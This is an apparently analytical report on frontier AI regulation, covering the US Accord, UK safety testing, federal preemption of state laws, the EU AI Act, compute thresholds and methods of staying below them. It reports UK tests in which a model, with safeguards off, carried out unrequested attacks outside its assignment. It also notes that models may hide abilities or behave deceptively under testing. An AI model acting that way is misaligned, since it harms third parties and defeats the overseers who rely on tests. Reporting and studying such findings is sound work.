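The Accord applies to companies "training and deploying frontier models" but does not define "frontier models". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), notes that far more companies deploy models than train them. The ambiguity matters little while the text binds only six companies that plainly build frontier models. It would matter more if Congress copied the wording into law, which the signatories accept may make sense "over time". On the same day, Trump gave officials 60 days to draft a statutory definition of "super intelligence", the term he now wants agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

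Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and it contains no penalty. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government proposed to regulate the outcomes of AI in particular applications, through existing regulators, instead of assigning rules to whole technologies. Later that year it founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before release. The institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent.

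The arrangement has produced a kind of public evidence that the US reviews have not. The institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others relied on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3% (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). A government can evidently learn a good deal about frontier models without defining them in law. But it learns only about the models that companies choose to share, and it cannot order a developer to act on the results.

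Ministers have treated the policy as open to change. The government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but its AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

### Voluntary commitments under competition

If the law does not define frontier models, most precautions before release depend on companies' promises, which competition gives them a reason to break. Anthropic warned California's legislators of this temptation when it supported SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic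 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

Anthropic could plausibly reply that a pause by one company does little good if less careful rivals carry on, but that is also the usual argument for a rule that binds them all. But a frontier statute would not necessarily have preserved the pledge. California's SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the change, because it lets each company set its own standards. Only a law with minimum standards, such as the proposed FRONTIER Act, could have prevented it.

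Supporters of voluntary arrangements value their ability to change quickly. The administration finished its review process about two months after the June order, and the signatories of the Accord gave themselves three months to hire auditors. New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed it. When models improve every few months, a commitment companies can revise in a week may address the risks better than a statute drafted two years ago.

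The same flexibility let a few executives stop the May draft overnight and let a new president end Biden's reporting rule on his first day. Legislators can combine some of the speed of a voluntary framework with the force of law by requiring companies to follow their own published policies, as California does, and by giving an agency the power to raise the minimum.

Consumer law already provides a weaker version of this. If a signatory of the Accord falsely announced that it had hired an independent auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The agency would have a much harder case against a company that openly withdrew a promise, as Anthropic did in February.

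## One national rule or separate state laws

The only US statutes specifically for frontier models are state laws. A developer usually releases the same model in every state at once, so companies fear having to satisfy up to fifty versions of the same duty. Congress could prevent this through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, but it would have to define which state laws are displaced. If it displaces state laws for models that the federal duties don't cover, those models will have no rules from either level of government.

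### Three positions

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one national standard. At a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said "the real question" was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". He worried that states would define AI products differently and that some services would leave states where compliance became too difficult, Keith reports. CCIA also opposes individual state bills. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that the bill "risks creating a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

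Schruers's clearest example of conflicting rules came from online safety. Some laws require a service to verify its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. The frontier AI laws of California and New York don't conflict in this way, because New York copied California's main definitions and most of its duties. So his example supports a national rule on age verification better than one on frontier models.

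The White House wants a rule that is light as well as uniform. In November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The administration's later legislative framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A strict federal law could give CCIA the harmonisation it asks for but would be more burdensome than the White House wants.

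Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, thinks states should try rules first. He calls them "laboratories of democracy" that give Congress examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. His own bill dealt with catastrophic risks, but he says states stepped in because Congress had not acted. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

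Alan Butler, who directs the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Representative Lori Trahan proposes "floor preemption" in her revision of the FRONTIER Act. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect the public better. Similarly, a state may set a minimum wage above the federal one but not below it.

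All of them accept some federal role in managing catastrophic risk, but they disagree about how much Congress should require and whether states may require more.

### How federal law displaces state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that contradicts it. In express preemption, Congress specifies in a statute which state laws are overridden. In conflict preemption, Congress has not specified this, and a court finds that a company cannot obey both laws or that the state law obstructs Congress's goals. Courts also sometimes conclude that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that states cannot add their own rules.

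If a federal law gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and a state law gave them 24, a developer could obey both by reporting within 24 hours. A court would probably see no conflict unless Congress had meant the longer deadline to protect developers. If federal law required developers to keep their reports secret and state law required them to publish them, nobody could obey both. Stricter state laws therefore tend to survive conflict preemption. Butler is content to rely on conflict preemption once a strong federal law exists, but companies that want a single rule need an express preemption clause.

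An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can displace state law only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president that power. Asked whether the administration could block state AI regulation, Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, answered, "Certainly not through an executive order alone".

Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, is consistent with that limit. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered "onerous", and made states with such laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. He also asked for legislation that would forbid conflicting state laws, a step he would not have needed if the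 order could void them.

The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. The conflict argument is weak against California's SB 53 because no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models. The threat to broadband money pressures legislators but leaves their statutes in force. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

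On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement that treats state laws such as Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A federal agency's binding regulation can displace state law if Congress authorised it, so EPIC's claim is too broad as a point about federal agencies. But a policy statement only sets out the agency's view, which courts can reject, and this one was still a proposal.

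#### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in decisions such as hiring and lending. It was not a frontier law, but the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over it.

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Act on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version relies mostly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Almost seven weeks after the signing, the FTC used the original Act as its example of a preempted law.

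The federal government may therefore be able to weaken a state law without winning a case. It is hard to know how much the lawsuits contributed, because Polis had reservations about the Act when he signed it in 2024 and legislators had already postponed it once. The episode left the legal question open, so California and New York cannot tell from it whether their laws would survive a challenge.

### Congress and the moratorium

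Senator Ted Cruz led the first serious attempt to pass preemption through Congress. His proposal, part of a budget bill, would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, to remove it. Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead", and by November Republicans were circulating similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

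The vote is weak evidence that senators oppose all preemption, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a bill that Blackburn herself was leading in March 2026, which combined preemption with protections for children and creators.

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March, while Blackburn was working on that bill. It wanted Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, and would still control where companies build data centres and how state governments use AI. Whether a burden is "undue" is a matter of judgment, so unless Congress made the term more precise, companies and states would need a court to decide whether each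 law qualified.

#### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan offered states more in return for displacing their laws. On 4 June they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft with binding duties for large frontier developers. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). States could still have regulated models at and after deployment.

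That boundary would be hard to apply. Suppose a state bans chatbots from encouraging self-harm, and a developer can comply only by retraining its model. The state would say it is regulating a product in use, while the developer would say the state is telling it how to build a model. On 16 June, 203 legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to Congress that industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The signatories were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

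The draft would also preempt state laws on matters other than catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said it would displace parts of California's SB 942, a law on watermarking AI-generated content, as well as AB 2013, under which developers must disclose in summary form what data they trained on (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft's safety duties were no substitute for either. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption.

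Members of Congress from both parties objected. Democrats who co-chair a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft's safety provisions and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the preemption enough to win over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

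Under section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they manage, test for and communicate about catastrophic risks
- having outsiders audit or verify that work
- reporting safety incidents to a government

States would lose much of their power to write frontier rules but keep four kinds of law: general laws that do not target AI developers, laws regulating the companies and people who use AI systems, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own agencies. A state attorney general who opts in could also receive incident reports and sue developers for the federal penalties, but would have to give way if the US attorney general brought the same case.

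Section 9 of the bill as introduced has no expiry date, so it would displace state rules until Congress changed the law. At the December panel, Fiefia criticised the bill for a three-year freeze, saying that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". That limit was in the June draft, and his objection is stronger against the bill as introduced.

#### What the clause leaves unclear

California could argue that the word "new" excludes SB 53's obligations, because the law has been in force since January 2026. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office described the clause in July as aimed at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "enforce" supports that reading, because a state can enforce a law it already has. If Congress wants to displace existing laws, it could make that clear by deleting "new".

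A larger problem is that the clause covers more developers than the duties do. The federal duties begin at 10^26 training operations, but section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model of any size, unless they only deploy it. The first two areas mostly concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk from frontier models, so states may still be able to require safety disclosures about smaller models. The third area also covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and is not limited to frontier models.

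Suppose a state required every AI developer to report the theft of a model's weights. A company whose stolen model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train would not have to report the theft under the federal bill, and section 9(b) would apparently void the state's rule. A court might avoid that result by relying on the heading, "Frontier AI incident reporting". Congress could prevent it more reliably by limiting the whole clause to frontier models.

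In other respects, the clause is narrower than the uniform national standard its sponsors describe. It does not mention whistleblowers, so SB 53's protections for safety staff seem to survive. It also does not mention bans on releasing a dangerous model, so a state could apparently revive the ban that New York removed from the RAISE Act, although a developer would argue that it conflicts with the federal scheme. The table applies each version of preemption to several state rules.

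| State rule | June draft | Section 9(b) | Trahan's proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework | Gives way for three years | Gives way, on the sponsors' reading | Survives only if more protective than the federal duty |
| AB 2013's summaries of training data | Gives way for three years | Appears to survive | Appears to survive |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Unclear | Appear to survive | Appear to survive |
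| Hypothetical duty to report stolen weights of any model | Unclear | Appears to give way | Appears to survive for models the federal law does not cover |
| Rules protecting minors who use chatbots | Survive if they regulate the deployed product | Survive | Survive |

#### One rule for the federal government too

Section 8 of the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground in any other way. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings, and the developer could challenge it in court.

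In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If Congress had already passed the bill, and the officials' reason was an imminent catastrophic risk, Anthropic could have asked a court to declare the restriction unenforceable. Companies that want predictable rules may value this limit on the administration's power as much as protection from differing state laws, but an administration that wants to act freely in an emergency has reason to resist it.

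### Trahan's floor

When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quoted Trahan praising it for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". On 19 November she released an outline that would make section 9(b) a minimum standard that states could exceed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

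A floor is simple for the minimum wage because everyone can see which of two hourly rates is higher. Frontier AI laws impose many duties, and one law may be stricter than another on some and laxer on others. Suppose a state requires two audits a year but lets a developer's subsidiary do them, while federal law requires one audit by an independent firm. If a court compares the laws clause by clause, the developer might need two audits by an independent firm. If it compares them as wholes, only the law it finds more protective would apply. Trahan had not published any bill text by the end of November, and one open question Broadband Breakfast lists is who would decide what counts as "more protective."

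Congress let stricter state laws stand alongside the federal health privacy rules, which define "more stringent" for matters such as a patient's access to records. A federal AI law could similarly define "more protective" to include a shorter reporting deadline or a lower compute threshold. The definition would have to be detailed, because "more protective" could also describe a law that gives developers more time to investigate before they report.

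A federal floor might not resolve CCIA's concern. A developer that releases one model nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's demands, and any state could raise them. Butler expects a sufficiently strong federal law to serve as a common standard anyway. He has some support so far, since New York gave up several stricter provisions to match California although federal law did not require it. But Illinois then added audits, so states do not always settle on the weaker version.

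Fiefia's laboratory argument also supports a floor more than it supports section 9(b). Under a floor, California could try monthly risk reports, and Congress could adopt them if they exposed dangers that quarterly reports missed. Section 9(b) would prevent this experiment. However, a floor would not let a state test whether lighter rules work equally well, which companies might find the most useful experiment.

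### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If the bill lapses in January, Trahan may introduce her own version.

The new majorities cannot pass a floor alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators and the signature of Trump, who has asked for a law that overrides burdensome state rules. Jung concluded in June that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise, and that still holds with the parties' positions reversed.

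Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments. If those states pass frontier laws, companies may come to prefer a federal minimum standard to no federal law.

### The European Union's answer

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national legislation. According to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. In US terms, this is closer to CCIA's position than to Trahan's. As an exception, Article 2 lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

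The Act divides supervision between the Commission and national authorities. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, so a developer like Meta deals with one authority under those rules. National authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and national legislatures set most of the penalties within limits in the Act. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint these authorities, and many missed the deadline. As a result, companies selling recruitment software had no regulator to consult in some countries, even though the rules were the same across the EU.

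A single law therefore does not guarantee uniform enforcement. The delays mattered less for frontier developers because the EU had centralised enforcement for them. The delays are also weak evidence about the American dispute, because slow national administrations caused them, not conflicting laws. No member state has tried a stricter frontier law, so the EU offers no evidence of what such laws would cost companies or whether they would make anyone safer.

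Under the FRONTIER Act, one federal official would write the rules, but the US attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could sue to enforce them. A developer might then face an active state enforcer in California and none in a state whose attorney general had not opted in, even though its duties would be the same in both.

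## Does training compute identify the dangerous models?

The FRONTIER Act and the state laws it would displace all start from 10^26 training operations, and the EU's upper tier starts from 10^25. Legislators who choose such a threshold assume that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous. Scholars dispute both assumptions, and the evidence has shifted since the main papers appeared in 2024.

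### The debate in 2024 and since

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gave the fullest early defence of using compute to identify models for regulation. Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available for finding general-purpose models that deserve oversight. It correlates with a model's capabilities, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can in principle check it. They saw a threshold as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely.

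Also, a company that cuts training compute to stay below a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model.

In July 2024, the computer scientist Sara Hooker published a critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also objected that a threshold ignores the many techniques that make a model much better without adding to its training compute.

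Both papers predate OpenAI's o1, which improves its answers by using more compute while it works on them. In October 2025 Heim returned to the subject as a co-author of *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. He and his three co-authors concede that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, but they still call compute the best available proxy. The study is not independent support for Heim's earlier view, but the concession is more telling because he helped make it.

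Ansari goes further and calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". But even he would keep thresholds to pre-screen models, so most of the disagreement is about how much to rely on this screening.

### How well compute predicts capability

The link between training compute and capability is clearest in pre-training. Erben and colleagues reproduce data that the research organisation Epoch AI collected on 231 language models. Models trained with more compute were generally better at predicting the next word of a text.

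Legislators worry about particular abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. Training compute correlates only weakly with a model's average score across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict the model's score on any single task.

Post-training is one reason that training compute can miss dangerous models. In one stage of post-training Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, developers collected pairs of answers and adjusted the model towards the more useful answer in each pair. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the underlying model. The average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such methods can greatly improve specific abilities. Under the accounting rules they propose, a developer would not normally have to track a stage that uses so little compute.

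Small models have also narrowed the gap with larger ones on some tests. On a standard set of mathematics problems, developers once needed a model with about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Researchers later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute originally used to train it. The improvement was narrow, and small models still seem to lack the flexibility to reason across subjects.

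Developers are using more compute for post-training. The study estimates that Meta's supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, whereas DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute budget on post-training to improve its reasoning. R1's gains were disproportionately large for that share of compute, but this is evidence from only one model, and others may not gain as much.

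Erben and colleagues write that compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept reusing the same base models and improved them with post-training that takes little compute, because capabilities could then rise while total compute barely changed. They saw no sign of this, but the expert group behind the study finished its work in June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5 while being more capable.

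GPT-5 is therefore evidence that a better model does not always need a larger training run. It is weaker evidence against the legal thresholds, because using less compute changes a model's legal status only if the total falls below a threshold. If a company halved the training compute of a model like Llama, from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^25 operations, the model would remain in the EU's upper tier.

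Better data and model designs gradually reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so newer models below a fixed threshold can match older ones above it. Nobody knows the rate precisely for the largest models, because measuring it would mean retraining them with and without each improvement, which is prohibitively expensive. If the compute needed halves every year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about three years and four months, but in only 20 months if it halves every six months.

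### From capability to danger

Even a perfect measure of general capability would measure risk imperfectly. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, questions whether training compute is sufficient, or even necessary, for estimating a model's risk (2025). Lenhart, Adams and colleagues point out in commentary for Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, that general-purpose models of any size can cause misinformation, bias and privacy violations. This objection applies more to the AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes fundamental rights, than to the US state laws, which concern catastrophes.

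Specialised biological models are a harder case for both approaches. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences might help someone design a pathogen, even if its training used far less compute than a leading chatbot's. President Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for such models, but no frontier law now in force has an equivalent.

Lowering the general threshold would not bring narrow biological models under California's law or the AI Act's upper tier, because both cover only models built for general use. A general threshold of 10^23 would also cover hundreds of ordinary models. Legislators who want to include biological models need a separate definition based on the training data or on what the model can do.

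### Four ways to stay below a threshold

A developer could also try to get a frontier model's abilities with less training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this. The US rules it covers, Biden's order and SB 1047, are not in force, so the table applies its analysis to the current laws and the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

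| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | EU counting rules | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | None; the compute moves to a later stage | Fine-tuning counts | Fine-tuning by the same developer counts |
| Distillation and other reuse of models | Up to about tenfold | The new model's training counts, as does generating unpublished data for it; training the older model does not | Only the new model's own training clearly counts |
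| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | Both stages probably count, with no adjustment for the saving | Both stages seem to count, with no adjustment for the saving |
| More compute for each answer | About a hundredfold, and more in mathematics and coding | Does not count | Does not count |

Heavy fine-tuning means training a model to just below the threshold, then training it much further and calling that fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which it becomes disguised retraining. They used a published relationship in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% improvement, the smallest they could reliably detect, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, so they proposed counting fine-tuning toward the threshold once it exceeds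 15% of the original training compute.

The EU and the two states chose the simpler rule of counting all the training compute. In California, a gap remains if two unrelated companies share the training. Suppose one trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 9 × 10^25 more. The total of 1.8 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used more than 10^26, so apparently neither is a frontier developer. If they did the same in the EU with a tenth of the compute, the second company would have used far more than a third of the original amount, so it would become the provider of a new model, presumably with a total of 1.8 × 10^25.

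**Reuse** includes distillation from a larger "teacher" model to a smaller "student". With some methods, a student can outperform its teachers. In one reinforcement learning experiment, an agent that learned from trained agents took about a tenth of the steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and later surpassed that agent's final performance by 42%.

Model expansion adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model. The larger model then learns faster than one trained from scratch. If training a model from scratch would take 2 × 10^25 operations, a 76% saving would reduce that to 4.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.

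**Using more compute on each answer** can improve a model's performance without extra training. A developer can have the model reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses around 10^11 on a request, and that using 10^14 might make it perform like a model trained with 10^26. On most tasks, the gains level off at about that point.

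Every answer in that example costs a thousand times as much, which limits the method's use. A company with millions of customers could hardly afford it, but a company or government that wanted a few very good answers, such as a list of flaws in a rival's software, might find it cheap compared with training a new model.

#### A distilled model in numbers

Suppose a company uses Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, as the teacher for a model with 40.5 billion parameters. The company trains the student on 15.6 trillion tokens, 4 trillion of which Llama generated, and does not publish the data.

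Training the student takes 6 × 40.5 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the teacher's total. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Generating Llama's 4 trillion tokens therefore takes 2 × 405 billion × 4 trillion, or about 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the total is about 7.0 × 10^24 operations, which keeps the student model below the EU threshold. But the guidelines also count the compute used to generate data that is later discarded. If Llama generated 8 trillion tokens and the company kept the better half, generating all 8 trillion would take about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. The total would rise to 1.03 × 10^25, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

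In California and New York, the student model is far below the threshold under either method of counting. Even if its teacher had used 10^26 operations, a student with a tenth of the compute would be at 10^25, which is about the EU threshold but only a tenth of the US one. The distillation clause that New York removed from the RAISE Act would have covered such a student if its teacher was a frontier model, because 10^25 operations cost around $10 million at SB 1047's prices, twice the clause's $5 million minimum.

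The tenfold saving is an optimistic assumption. Pistillo and Villalobos base it partly on students that are about a tenth of their teacher's size, but a smaller model does not necessarily match its teacher. In one direct comparison they cite, the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less compute. At that rate, a student equal to Llama would need about 1.5 × 10^25 operations and would remain in the EU's upper tier. Distillation is therefore a serious gap for models moderately above a threshold, but no one has yet shown that it can bring the very largest models below one.

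Under California's SB 53, a large developer that trained a teacher model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, even if it sells only the distilled student. But a company that buys another developer's outputs and trains a student on them has no duties under the law.

### Who checks the number

Regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari points out in his earlier paper on hardware that regulators have no independent technical way to tell whether a company has declared every training run.

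Honest companies can reach different figures too. When Erben and colleagues compared estimates based on parameters with estimates based on chip time for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that companies report both figures and use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). An error of this size would not change the status of a model at 5 × 10^25 operations, but it could change the status of one at 9 × 10^24.

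Which computation is included can matter much more. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from it took only about 10^11. A developer that left out the self-play would report less than 0.2% of the total. Erben and colleagues would count self-play because the moves depend on the model's current state and have little value for training anything else.

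They are less strict about combined models. If a company builds one model from ten others, each trained with 10^25 operations, its compute could be counted as 10^26 operations (the sum) or 10^25 (the largest single figure). They recommend the largest single figure but admit that a company could use this rule to hide compute.

If the AI Office suspects that a company has reported a false compute figure, it can request both estimates and compare them with the model's energy use. This would expose careless reporting, but a company could invent a consistent set of numbers. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That would catch some companies that underreported, but it would also flag companies that had found a better way to train.

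Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, since they already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can identify AI training from these records with 95% accuracy when customers cooperate, according to Ansari, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work. A developer could also split a training run between several cloud companies or train in its own data centre. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the AI Office would often need help from other governments. Chips that count their own operations would provide better evidence, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

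Heim and Koessler listed external verifiability as an advantage of training compute, but so far that advantage is mostly potential. A company planning a very large training run would still struggle to hide it from its staff and suppliers, so protected whistleblowing is one of the more practical checks.

### Testing what a model can do

Regulators could instead measure capability directly. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's research service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models under the AI Act. They cover compute, generality, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety tests and reach. The studies informed the Commission's guidelines but do not represent its position.

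Because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, varied test results can be reduced to a few numbers. The study of high-impact capabilities in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* does this with principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the common factors behind many scores. The AI Office could then compare a model with the most advanced models, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities requires. However, a summary score has a similar weakness to compute, because a model with one dangerous skill and otherwise mediocre results would look unremarkable.

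*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for the lower tier, general-purpose models. It would score models in separate areas, such as logical reasoning, and combine the scores into a measure of generality. This would test directly whether a model is general-purpose, whereas the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP is only an indication.

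Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine when a modified model becomes a new one. A regulator can compare the two models' behaviour directly or rely on a proxy such as the compute used for fine-tuning, as the Commission's one-third rule does. They call for experiments on how well such proxies predict changes in behaviour, so there is still little scientific basis for any particular fraction.

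### Compute and its rivals

The table compares four measures by whether a developer knows the result before training, whether anyone can measure it reliably, and how hard it is to manipulate. The first two criteria resemble those of the California working group.

| Measure | Known before training | Measurable | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, once the law says what counts | Partly; distillation and more compute per answer get around it |
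| Training cost | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, but the result depends on prices and on which costs count | Partly; most methods that save compute also save money |
| Capability tests | No, only as a forecast | In part; experts disagree about which tests to trust | No; a developer can test badly, and a model may hide its abilities |
| Number of users | No | Yes for online services, hardly for downloadable models | Partly; a company can limit sales and keep its strongest model for itself |

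Training cost adds little to compute as an indicator of danger, although it is a better indicator of whether a company can afford to comply. User numbers are better suited to widespread harms such as bias, but are a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, which may take only one user.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators want to know, and they are the only measure here that could identify a small but dangerous model. They are also the easiest to distort if the developer runs them. Lenhart and colleagues note that a company may fail to test a model properly before release, whether to avoid regulation or for other reasons, and that some models have behaved deceptively under testing. A government institute could run the tests instead, but it would need access to the models and enough staff to test every plausible candidate.

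That need for staff is the best remaining argument for a compute threshold, because testers can use it to decide which models to examine first. It also favours the EU's law over the American ones, because the AI Act follows the compute filter with procedures for rebuttal and designation. In California and New York, test results cannot change whether the law covers a model.

### What evidence would settle the dispute

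Part of the disagreement is about whether a threshold is meant to help regulators learn what the newest models can do or to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. Erben and colleagues consider both purposes. Compute serves the first reasonably well while the leading models still come from the largest training runs. It serves the second badly because the same ability takes less compute to produce over time, so regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold. They prefer the first purpose and would raise the EU threshold to 10^26.

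For either purpose, the most useful evidence would be results from the same tests of biological and hacking ability, given to many models on both sides of a threshold. If models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations rarely matched those trained with more, the filter would be working. If they often did, legislators would need capability tests at the first stage as well. Repeating the tests every few months would show how long a dangerous ability takes to spread to models below the threshold. The testers should also vary how much compute each model can use per answer, since a small model might pass only when it can use a lot.

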